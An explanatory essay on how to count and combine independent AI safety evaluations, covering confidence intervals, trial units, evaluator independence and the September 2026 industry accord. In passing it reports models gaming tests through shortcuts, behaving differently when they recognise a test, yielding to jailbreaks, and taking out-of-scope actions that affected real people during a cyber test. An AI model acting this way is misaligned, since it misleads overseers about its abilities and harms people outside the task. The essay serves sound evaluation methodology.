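# How many independent evaluations an AI safety claim needs before the results can be combined

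## What a safety claim, an evaluation and a combined figure are

An AI safety claim is a statement about an AI system's dangerous behaviour that a test could support or refute. "This assistant leaks confidential data in fewer than 10% of tasks" is a safety claim, while "this assistant is responsible" is too vague to be one. An evaluation is one party's test of one claim on one version of a system, from the setup to the scored result. Several parties often test the same system for the same danger, and a regulator or a company's board then wants to know what their results show together. A combined figure is a single number or verdict based on those evaluations.

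Medical researchers have long combined the results of clinical trials this way and have worked out rules for when they can do so. AI has few such rules. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that closed in March 2026, that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

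### What the testers test

An evaluator can test a model alone or a system built on it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generation, and a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a chat interface, for practical use. A result for the model alone may not hold for the system. A content filter may stop a leak that the model alone would have caused, while access to a mailbox gives the model messages it could leak.

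An evaluation's result depends on the software around the model as well as the model itself. OpenAI calls this software the "harness", and it includes the prompts, tools, memory and retry rules that let a model work through a task. The result also depends on how many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) the model may use. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still improving at the highest budget. Two careful evaluators can therefore publish different numbers for the same model because one allowed it more tokens.

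OpenAI recommends that every report name the claim being tested and the model, its settings, tools, harness, safeguards and budget. Many reports leave some of this out. NIST has written that many AI evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured".

### Kinds of test

The simplest test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Anyone with access can run it, and the result is a rate, such as the share of harmful requests the model refused. But the questions may have leaked into the model's training data, and Bengio and colleagues note that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them.

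In a red-team campaign, people or programs actively search for failures, and each attempt builds on the last. The 2026 paper *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* contrasts red-teaming with a benchmark's fixed inputs, describing it as dynamic, and as adversarial rather than representative of a population. If a red team breaks a system in 30 of 100 attempts, the 30% reflects the attackers' skill and patience, and gives little idea of how often an ordinary user would meet the failure. Bengio and colleagues list several factors that affect a campaign's outcome, including who is on the team, what instructions they have and how many rounds of attack they make.

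Agent tasks are newer. The evaluator gives the system a job with many steps and tools such as email or a code editor, then checks what the system did. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) sorts safety benchmarks by whether they test a model or an agent, whether they run for one turn or several, and whether the environment is simulated or executable. SafePro, an agent test, has 275 professional tasks from 51 occupations. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), most models behaved unsafely in about half or more of those tasks.

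Scoring an agent takes judgement, which can change the result substantially. METR, a non-profit evaluator, estimates the longest task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. According to OpenAI's playbook, METR first estimated roughly 13 hours for GPT-5.4. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting shortcuts in the tests. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

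A single evaluation can also mix these types. AgentHarm is a fixed set of harmful agent tasks, but a tester can add a jailbreak template, which is text designed to get a model to ignore its safety training. When testers did this with the older model GPT-4o, its refusal rate dropped from 49% to 14%. Both rates are correct for the same model on the same benchmark, but their average would describe neither condition.

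### Who tests

Developers test their own models first and usually publish some of the results in a "system card" when they release a model. Government institutes, including the UK institute and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test models, as do non-profits such as METR, SecureBio (which specialises in biology) and Transluce. Commercial firms have recently begun to do so too. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consultancy Accenture would work inside the company. An organisation that tests a system it neither built nor sells is a third-party evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes an estimate of a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide.

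Independent evaluators work under conditions that the developers largely set. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release, and SecureBio says it got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment to fit the time it had. A short test can still be sound for what it covers, but it is a different measurement from a long one, and anyone combining them needs to know that. Evaluators may also share staff, methods and friendships with the developers and with each other, which affects how much a second evaluation adds.

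### Which claims an average suits

Averaging makes sense for rates, for some comparisons, and hardly ever for claims that something cannot happen.

A rate claim is a claim about how often a failure occurs, such as "fails in under 10% of tasks". If several evaluators have sampled similar tasks under similar conditions, their results all estimate the same failure rate. Some estimates will be too high by chance and others too low, so averaging them partly cancels the errors.

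An impossibility claim states that nobody can make the system do some particular thing, and a rarity claim states that it almost never happens. One verified counterexample refutes an impossibility claim, whatever the other evaluators found. When the UK institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that drew out forbidden hacking content across all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. Suppose four other teams had each produced a clean result, meaning that they looked for a failure and found none. Reporting that one team in five succeeded would be accurate but wouldn't help anyone decide whether the safeguards hold, since an attacker needs only the method that works. The four clean results would still be evidence about how hard the attack is to find. Bengio and colleagues warn that bugs often escape detection, particularly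 when a red team has limited access or resources.

Claims about a model's capabilities work in much the same way. OpenAI treats a score that is still rising with budget as a lower bound. If one evaluator gets a model to complete 20% of a set of dangerous tasks and another, with better tools, gets it to complete 60%, the 40% average is lower than what the model has already achieved.

A comparison claim, such as "safer than the last version", concerns a difference. Averaging can work if each evaluator tested both versions in the same way, because a strict grader is then strict with both and the difference remains. It fails if different evaluators tested the two versions. If a lenient tester reports 4% for the new version and a harsh one reported 20% for the old, the gap may reflect only how strictly each one grades. When METR expanded its task set and changed the software that runs its tests,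 it re-evaluated models under the new setup so that their scores stayed comparable.

### The commitments of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists four layers of checks. Each company will run internal controls on its models, and an internal team will verify that the controls work. An independent external auditor will also assess whether they work, and a committee of the company's board will receive both reports. The accord followed a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI reached beyond their test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump,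 Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

The accord is voluntary. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) says it has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called the pledge "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote its only reference to compulsion, which says it may "over time" make sense to turn the steps into law. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on December 3 the White House said the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and would aim for a first review by their board committees by January 31, 2027.

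So within weeks, board members who are mostly not statisticians could have an internal report and an external one on the same system, perhaps along with older third-party evaluations. They will want a single answer. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, found no standard for a rigorous audit, so it is unsettled what an external auditor must do to produce a good report. Checking that a company's controls operate is also a different job from measuring how often its model misbehaves, and the accord's wording, "auditor or evaluator", allows either.

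### Five reports on one assistant

In this invented example, a company sells an office assistant that reads mail and files and carries out tasks for its users. The company claims that the assistant leaks confidential data in fewer than 10% of tasks. Five parties test the claim on 200 tasks each. The developer counts 4 leaks, evaluator A counts 8, B counts 18, C counts 40 and D counts 8. D reran A's scripts and used A's grader, the program that decides whether an outcome counts as a leak.

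These counts are only estimates of the assistant's true leak rate, its rate across all the tasks of this kind that it could meet. B saw 18 leaks in 200 tasks, or 9%, but might have seen 14 or 23 in a different set of 200. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for analysing test results, describes an evaluation as an experiment with a noisy result and criticises reporting scores as if they were exact. The usual remedy is to report a 95% confidence interval, a range around the measured rate. If B repeated the whole test many times and calculated a new range each time, about 95 in every 100 of those ranges would contain the true rate. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST's draft guidance recommends that evaluators report such intervals or a similar measure of uncertainty.

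For a pass-or-fail result the simplest formula, which *AdaPlanBench* (2026) uses for its own scores, is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the measured rate and n the number of tasks. For B, p is 0.09 and n is 200. The square root comes to about 0.020, and 1.96 times that is about 0.04, so the interval runs from 5% to 13%. It straddles 10%, which means that B's report alone neither confirms the claim nor refutes it. Because n sits under a square root, B would need four times as many tasks to halve the width.

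| Report | Leaks in 200 tasks | Leak rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 4 | 2% | 0.1% to 3.9% |
| Evaluator A | 8 | 4% | 1.3% to 6.7% |
| Evaluator B | 18 | 9% | 5.0% to 13.0% |
| Evaluator C | 40 | 20% | 14.5% to 25.5% |
| Evaluator D | 8 | 4% | 1.3% to 6.7% |

The formula is less accurate when there are few failures. The Wilson interval, which *CogniLoad* (2025) uses, gives a range of 0.8% to 5.0% for the developer's result instead. A more serious limit of both formulas is that they account only for chance in which tasks were sampled. If a grader misses half the leaks, the interval will surround the wrong rate, and running more tasks will narrow it without correcting the error.

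Simple pooling merges the reports by treating them as one large test. The five reports contain 78 leaks in 1,000 tasks, or 7.8%, and the formula gives an interval of about 6.1% to 9.5%. This interval is narrower than any single report's and lies entirely below 10%, so the claim appears to stand. However, only one of the five separate intervals, B's, contains 7.8%. The next sections test the pooled result, starting with whether there are really five evaluations to pool.

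## Deciding what counts as one evaluation

Simple pooling treated the five reports on the office assistant as five evaluations. Reports and evaluations often don't match one to one, though. A single test can lead to several reports, one report can cover a dozen tests, and some reports involve no testing at all. Whoever combines the results therefore has to count the evaluations first, in this order:

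1. Write down the claim, including the version of the system, its safeguards and what the rate is a rate of (tasks, prompts, attacks).
2. List every report that might bear on the claim.
3. Remove reports that tested a different claim, a different version or different safeguards.
4. Merge reports of the same test.
5. For each test that remains, fix the trial unit, which is the thing that counts as one independent observation.
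6. Settle the hard cases, such as reviews, repeat tests and the developer's own test.

The number of evaluations left at the end is k. Many of these steps are judgement calls, and anyone who has seen the results will be tempted to make the calls that give the answer they want, so it helps to write down the claim and the rules before reading the reports.

### The claim and the list of reports

A claim has to be much narrower than a topic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning by acting against their developers' intentions. The argument has eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from the misalignment Anthropic already knows about is low. A test of covert capabilities adds little support to the claim about known misalignment,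 so "is the model aligned?" is too broad a question to count evaluations under.

The same document also covers the risk that models will automate AI research. METR reviewed the misalignment section in October 2026 and the automated research section in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but adds that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR examined the same document twice but reached conclusions on two different claims, so those conclusions should not be combined.

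Counting reports can also give too low a total, because a long report may contain evidence on several claims. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* covers 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026, in which its researchers identified 1,120 distinct findings, about two and a half per report. Some documents look like evaluations but don't test any models. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, compares that card with earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its purpose was to judge the documentation, so it should not be counted.

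The list should include unpublished tests where possible. OpenAI reviews and approves what outside assessors publish about their work for it, to protect confidential information and check facts, according to *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). This is not evidence that OpenAI has buried a bad result, but if bad results were less likely to be published for any reason, a list of published reports would make the system look safer than it is. The simplest precaution is to ask the developer for a list of every external test it commissioned, finished or not, and to publish that list with the results.

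### Checking that the tests match

Two evaluators can use the same model and still test different systems. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants of one checkpoint (a saved copy of a model) with different safeguards. In one benchmark, SecureBio asked the variants for help evading the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders.

| Variant of GPT-6.2 Astra | Share of requests refused |
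|---|---|
| No biological safeguards | 0% |
| Separate biology filters off, first variant | 2.1% |
| Separate biology filters off, updated variant | 100% |
| Full production safeguards (three configurations) | 100% |

OpenAI supplied the updated variant after SecureBio reported the low refusal rate. One evaluator testing in the last days of October and another testing a week or two later could have published refusal rates of 2% and 100% for what both called GPT-6.2 Astra with its biology filters off.

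A test without safeguards can't replace a test of the product. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the model, with its cyber safeguards off, against a simulated company network, and warned that the results do not reflect performance in public deployment. The results are good evidence for a claim about what the model can do, but they shouldn't be pooled with tests of what an ordinary customer can get it to do.

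Results from early snapshots are harder to count. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, reported in late 2025 that AISI had tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that outside assessors of GPT-5 had received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. A result from a snapshot should count only if the developer documents what changed afterwards and the change could not plausibly affect the behaviour in question. Anthropic took a useful step by getting summaries of outside testers' initial findings so that it could try to reproduce them on the snapshots and the final versions.

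The tasks have to suit the claim as well. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared the prompts in two widely used attack benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries, so a failure rate on those prompts can't support a claim about ordinary use. It might still support a claim about deliberate attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attackers' prompts to check it against.

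Evaluators can still write their own tasks within the scope of the claim and choose their own tools and graders. A board that asks several evaluators wants this variety because one team may be good at finding problems that another misses.

### Merging reports of one test

In the summer of 2026 AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and left the internet connection on. In 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. AISI published its report on August 4. In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the same runs more closely.

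Both documents are worth reading, but they describe the same test. Counting them as two tests would give 18 incidents in 86 runs. The rate would still be 21%, but the 95% interval would shrink from about 9%–33% to about 12%–30%. Duplicates can make an estimate look more certain than it is, even when they don't change the estimate itself.

A revised review should normally replace the earlier version, so the two count as one evaluation. For example, in March METR (2026) released two reviews of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, one for the February 11 text and one for the March 3 text. In May METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of the automated-research section of Anthropic's February risk report.

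The hardest duplicates to spot are in system cards. A developer often summarises an outside test in its card, while the evaluator publishes a separate account elsewhere. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI summarises an evaluator's main findings and the evaluator checks the summary for accuracy. The two accounts may differ in wording and emphasis, so it is best to match them by dates, system version and raw counts.

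### The trial unit

Kaur's paper explains most clearly why the choice of what to count as one trial matters. In a benchmark with fixed prompts, each prompt can be a trial. When an expert sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the answer to the last, the whole campaign is one trial. Kaur says that counting the probes separately is the most likely way to misuse these statistics in the evaluator's favour.

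Suppose an expert attacks the office assistant and finds on the twelfth probe that it will paste a confidential file into a spreadsheet when asked for a "summary table". The expert then sends 88 variations on that request, and 60 of them work. Reporting "61 leaks in 100 trials", with a confidence interval around 61%, would be meaningless because the expert sent the last 88 probes only because the twelfth worked. The 100 probes make up one campaign, which found a leak. To estimate how often campaigns succeed, the evaluator must repeat the campaign from the start, with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. If four of five such campaigns found a leak, the result would be 4 out of 5.

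The unit also has to match the claim. Kaur's example is the model card of Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023. Anthropic gave the model 328 prompts and sampled five responses to each. In four cases the model produced a response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal.

With the prompt as the unit, the failure rate is 4 in 328, or 1.2%, and Kaur gives an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. The exact method uses the probability of each possible count, so it works better with small numbers than the simple formula. This result would support a claim that the model fails on fewer than 5% of prompts like these.

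Users receive responses, but the card doesn't show how often a response is harmful, because Anthropic scored 1,640 responses and published only the number of prompts that failed. Dividing 4 by 1,640 gives 0.24%, a fifth of the rate per prompt, but that would be right only if each of the four failed prompts had drawn exactly one harmful response. Anthropic noted that the model failed in about half of its responses to one of them. If a single harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, there were more than 4 and at most 20 harmful responses, so the rate in this sample is above 0.24% and at most 1.2%.

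Responses to the same prompt tend to fail together, and so do prompts written from the same template. The standard correction divides the number of trials by a penalty for this clustering:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × c)

Here m is the average number of trials in a cluster and c is the correlation within clusters, from 0 for none to 1 for identical outcomes. With ten trials per cluster and a correlation of only 0.1, the penalty is 1.9. If evaluator B had made its 200 tasks from 20 templates with this correlation, they would carry about as much information as 105 unrelated tasks, and B's interval would widen from 5%–13% to roughly 3.5%–14.5%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends modelling the clustering directly where it is substantial.

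Developers rarely publish the figures needed for this calculation. In a preliminary look at nine disclosures by leading AI companies, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers of failures and trials, and none that gave the correlation. An evaluator can fix this with little effort by reporting the trial unit, the number of trials and failures in that unit, and how many responses it sampled per prompt.

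Running more trials within one evaluation doesn't increase k. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model broke into AISI's simulated network in all 12 attempts. If each attempt started afresh, AISI has 12 trials of the model, but they share one network, one team and one way of scoring. A thirteenth attempt would make AISI's result more precise, but k would still be one. In the same way, B's 200 tasks test the office assistant 200 times but B's grader only once.

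### Reviews, repeat tests and the developer's own results

Companies use "third-party assessment" for several activities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop AI models, sorts these by purpose in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025): confirming the developer's work, checking whether its conclusions hold up under other methods, and supplementing its staff. When counting evaluations, the useful question is whether the assessor produces new test results.

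| Type of assessment | What the assessor does | New test results? |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | Reruns the developer's tests | Yes |
| Methodology review | Examines the design of the tests | No |
| Holistic review | Examines the reasoning from results to conclusion | No |
| Open-ended assessment | Tests with its own methods | Yes |
| Adversarial testing | Tries to defeat the safeguards | Yes |
| Supplementation | Designs or runs tests for the developer | Sometimes, as part of the developer's testing |

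An outside review adds nothing to k, even when it is the sensible choice. When OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, it tested whether someone could retrain the model to be dangerous in biology or hacking. It did the retraining itself and asked outside assessors to criticise its methods and results, because few organisations outside the big AI companies have the equipment and skills for these experiments. The assessors' recommendations changed the final procedure, but OpenAI still produced the only set of results.

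For METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during that process. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But METR tested no models for the review, so if Anthropic's tests had missed some behaviour, METR would probably have missed it too.

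An expert review of the developer's evidence doesn't produce another estimate of how often the system fails. It may still catch a flaw that a careless new test would not, and the Frontier Model Forum credits holistic reviews with finding gaps that testing alone may miss. That is a good reason to publish the review beside the combined figure, and perhaps to trust the developer's evidence more or less because of it.

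Some documents mix review and evaluation. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) drew partly on measurements that METR had made earlier for other purposes. Those measurements can count once, under the test that produced them, but the review that cites them doesn't count as another evaluation. METR's November review is closer to a fresh assessment, since Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data that METR could analyse in its own way. I would still keep it out of a combined failure rate, because a new analysis of a developer's data still lacks whatever the developer failed to record.

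Expert panels also produce new data, though it is more subjective. For GPT-5, OpenAI invited specialists to try their own biology scenarios on a version of the model that refuses nothing, and to score how much it would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. The panel counts as one evaluation of a claim about how much the model helps, regardless of its size, because OpenAI recruited and briefed the experts together and gave them the same model.

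Whether two tests by the same evaluator count as one evaluation depends on what changed between them. If the evaluator ran new tasks on the same version with the same setup, the two batches form one evaluation with more trials. If the system changed, as it did between SecureBio's two rounds on GPT-6.2 Astra, only the round that tested the version the claim covers counts.

A team should count only once towards each claim, however many methods it uses. SecureBio, for example, tested GPT-6.2 Astra with knowledge benchmarks, agent tasks, a refusal benchmark and manual probing by virologists. Most of these bear on different claims, since a model's knowledge of virology is separate from its refusal to discuss it. Where two methods address the same claim, the team should contribute a single figure, either from a main method it named in advance or by combining its own results. Similarly, Anthropic's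 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports five cyber benchmarks and an external test by AISI, but these six results come from at most two parties.

People argue most about whether to count the developer's own test. Developers know their systems best and often have more time and access than any outsider. But a developer also chooses the settings, has usually seen earlier results on similar tests, and gains from a low failure rate. A board usually wants the combined figure as a check on the developer's claim, and including the developer's result partly defeats that purpose. The developer's result should therefore appear beside the combined figure, with its method. However, nobody should set aside a failure that the developer found and outsiders missed, especially when the claim is that something never happens.

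### How many evaluations recent models have had

The Future of Life Institute's late 2025 comparison is the broadest, but the models it covers are now at least a generation old.

| Model | Outside evaluators named | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9 | Biology, hacking, AI research, deception, jailbreaks and others |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | Misalignment |
| GLM-4.6 | 1 | General safety |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None by name | Several; the developer reported external tests |
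| Grok 4 | None by name | Not given; the developer reported external tests |
| Llama 4, R1, Qwen3-Max | No mention of external tests | Unknown |

Nine evaluators are listed for GPT-5, but few of them tested the same thing. One was Microsoft's red team, which was not a third party in the sense used here because Microsoft sold OpenAI's models through its cloud service. Of the other eight, three looked at biological capabilities (SecureBio, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation) and three at hacking capabilities. Only METR is listed for the automation of AI research. These counts are upper limits on how many evaluators tested the same claim, because the list gives only topics and two evaluators on one topic may have tested different claims.

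The 2026 system cards look similar. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes external alignment evaluations by AISI and Apollo Research, a non-profit that studies deceptive behaviour in models, and one external evaluation by AISI of how well people can monitor the model. Anthropic cited METR's external testing on automated AI research when it released Claude Fable 5, and cited METR again for Fable 5.1. So for one precise claim about one version of a model, a board should expect perhaps one to three external evaluations, and sometimes none that it can identify.

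For several models, the number of independent evaluations (k) can't be established. Google DeepMind and xAI both told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders had tested their models, but neither named the testers, so a reader can't tell whether two reports come from the same organisation. For Llama 4, R1 and Qwen3-Max, the lack of any mention of outside testing could mean that there was none or that the developer didn't disclose it. The right entry for k is then "unknown", with the reason, because entering zero or a guess would present missing information as a result.

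### The office assistant, counted

In the running example, the claim is that the assistant leaks confidential data in fewer than 10% of tasks. All five parties tested the same release with the same safeguards. Each party started the assistant afresh for every task and used tasks that did not share templates, so each task counts as one trial. Each report describes a separate test, so no reports need to be merged.

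The rule for developers' own results excludes the developer's test. Its leak rate, 2%, is the lowest of the five, but the rule would exclude it even at 20%. The remaining four reports have 74 leaks in 800 tasks, or 9.25%. The simple formula gives an interval of about 7.2% to 11.3%.

With all five reports, the interval ended at 9.5% and the claim seemed to hold. Now the interval includes 10%, so the pooled data are inconclusive. Evaluator D still counts for now because it ran 200 tasks of its own, though with A's scripts and grader.

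## Deciding how independent the evaluations are

The office assistant has had four outside evaluations, but evaluator D used evaluator A's scripts and grader. If that grader overlooks some kind of leak, A and D will both report a leak rate that is too low, and D will appear to confirm A. D could therefore be a poor check on A even if it has no connection with the company that sells the assistant.

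"Independent" has two meanings here. An evaluator is independent of the developer if the developer doesn't control its income, its access to the system or what it publishes. An evaluator that depends on the developer has a motive to soften a bad result. Evaluators are independent of each other if they don't share sources of error, such as a question set, agent software, a grader, or advice on how to draw out a model's abilities. If they share a faulty grader, for example, they can all be honest and still be wrong in the same direction.

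An evaluation can have one kind of independence without the other. A university group that takes no money from AI companies, but has a company's model grade that same model's answers, is independent of the developer but shares its blind spots. OpenAI's researchers aren't independent of OpenAI, but they can compare a safety test with records of real use, which outsiders rarely see. In November 2026, they did this and found an error in the test that rerunning it could not have revealed.

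### Who pays, who grants access and who may publish

An outside evaluator needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually grant access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. Examples of this influence include SecureBio's four days with Astra, OpenAI's approval of what its assessors publish, and Anthropic's right to veto METR's review. These examples don't show that a developer changed a result, but readers of a published report usually can't check whether one did.

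The concern that money can compromise an evaluator's independence is older than AI. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. Many AI evaluators are small, so they could depend on one company's regular contracts to stay in business. Some of their staff may come from AI companies and still hold shares that they can't yet sell, and others may hope to work for a company they are testing. Koivula and Tlaie note that in financial auditing such incentives push findings towards what management wants, even without outright fraud.

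Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would choose and pay the evaluators. Each leading company would contribute perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at 2025 levels, and an independent non-profit would run the fund. Evaluators would also rotate between companies after a set period. This would remove the most obvious pressure, since a harsh evaluator could no longer lose its client. But most of the money would still come from the companies under test, with the first instalment from the developers' own Frontier Model Forum, so evaluators as a group might still hesitate to upset the industry. They would also still need each company's permission to see an unreleased model, as would a government institute that takes no industry money.

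Brundage and colleagues want safeguards that would work under any payment system, such as disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a friendly auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between auditing and industry. They also want people to urgently explore new ways of paying auditors. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change what employers did.

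More access can also bring an evaluator closer to the developer. An outsider who works inside the company, as Accenture's evaluators are to do at Anthropic, can see internal records and ask staff questions, but also relies on the company for a desk, a login and day-to-day goodwill. OpenAI has announced that it will allow some form of embedded evaluator too, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197*. I think the extra access is usually worth having, provided the contract protects the evaluator's right to publish, because an evaluator kept at a distance has to take more of the developer's statements on trust.

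### Sources of error that evaluators share

Evaluators can share an error at any stage of a test. If two of them use the same question set, an error in the answer key affects both results. If they use the same agent software and it can't open attachments, neither will see the model leak an attached file. If the developer gives every evaluator the same advice on getting the best from the model, and that advice omits a useful technique, they will all underestimate what the model can do.

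Researchers have studied graders the most. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compares four automatic graders with human labels on the same 2,160 agent episodes. Each grader had its own consistent bias. When an AI judge graded an episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it matched the benchmark's built-in scoring only 56.2% of the time. If two organisations use a grader like this, they will get very similar results whether or not those results are correct.

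A grader may also favour answers from its own company's models. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), researchers had models from four providers grade the medical answers of all four. The odds of a favourable grade were about 40% higher when judge and answer came from the same provider, after allowing for how lenient each judge was in general. GPT-5.5 rose from third place to second when it was the only judge of its own answers. The effect was modest, and the evidence for it is thin because the study covered only four providers. Dropping any one judge did not change the full panel's ranking.

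Evaluators can make the same mistakes even when they share no software. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence*, describe an experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated. Later theory attributed this to some inputs being hard for everyone. Similarly, four evaluators with separate graders may all miss a leak that the assistant has disguised as a harmless summary.

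### Two scales of independence

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, gives every piece of evidence an independence level from I0 to I3. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three questions: who controls the auditor, what technology the auditor shares with the system under audit, and who could have altered the records. The shared technology, which they call the "substrate", includes the model, its tools, its safety filters and the computers it runs on.

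| Level | R-BED: who produced the evidence | *Who Audits Whom*: who controls the auditor | *Who Audits Whom*: shared technology | *Who Audits Whom*: the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The team that builds or runs the system | The same team | Same model, prompts, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A separate team in the same reporting line | A separate team in the same reporting line | Different model version, but common tools, filters or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
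| 2 | An internal function with its own reporting line | A separate organisation that the audited company hires and pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed logs with an outside witness, so later changes show |
| 3 | An external party with no commercial dependence on the outcome | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No AI component in common | Records from secure hardware that also guards against invented entries |

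The R-BED scale has no obvious place for an outside firm that the developer pays. I2 is for internal functions, and I3 rules out commercial dependence. The gap is awkward because companies that signed the September accord have agreed to hire external auditors. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, those auditors would get a 2 for control.

Srivastava's scale measures only how separate the producer is from the developer, and the paper says that independence doesn't make evidence correct. If D took no money from the assistant's maker, its report could be rated I3 and still repeat every error in A's grader. Ghanem and Al-Bander come closer to this problem by asking whether the auditor shares technology with the audited system, and a board can ask the same question about two evaluators.

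They also calculated how much each kind of independence might help, using numbers they chose rather than measured. In their calculation, an outside firm that relies on the same model family as the audited agent catches about 10% of the faults the agent missed and reports 90% of those, so it reports about 9% of the missed faults. An in-house team using different technology catches 86% but reports only 60% of those, so it reports about 52%.

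That 52% assumes that the in-house team's technology shares very few errors with the audited agent. If their errors overlap about as much as those of the nine AI judges in the experiment described below, the figure falls to about 31%. The model also leaves out anything the human auditors would notice themselves. The exact numbers therefore mean little, but the calculation is a good reason not to assume that an outside firm is the better check just because it is outside.

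### The effective number of evaluations

If evaluators tend to make the same mistakes, three evaluations give a board less information than three fully independent ones would. The shared-error correlation, ρ, measures how strong that tendency is, from 0 for none to 1 for identical errors. The effective number of evaluations is the number of fully independent evaluations that would give as much information as the k evaluations the board has.

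Suppose each of k evaluators reports the true failure rate plus an error with an expected value of zero. Each error has the same variance, σ², which is the average of its square. Any two errors have correlation ρ, so their covariance (the average of their product) is ρσ².

To get the variance of the k errors added together, add the k variances and then the covariance for each ordered pair of evaluators. There are k(k − 1) such pairs. Averaging divides the sum of the errors by k, which divides the variance by k²:

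variance of the average = (kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²) / k² = (σ² / k) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With fully independent evaluations, ρ is 0 and the variance is σ² divided by their number. Setting the two variances equal gives

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Survey statisticians call the denominator the design effect. The formula is the same as the earlier correction for clustered tasks, with evaluators in place of tasks. As k grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, and extra evaluations cannot raise it above that limit.

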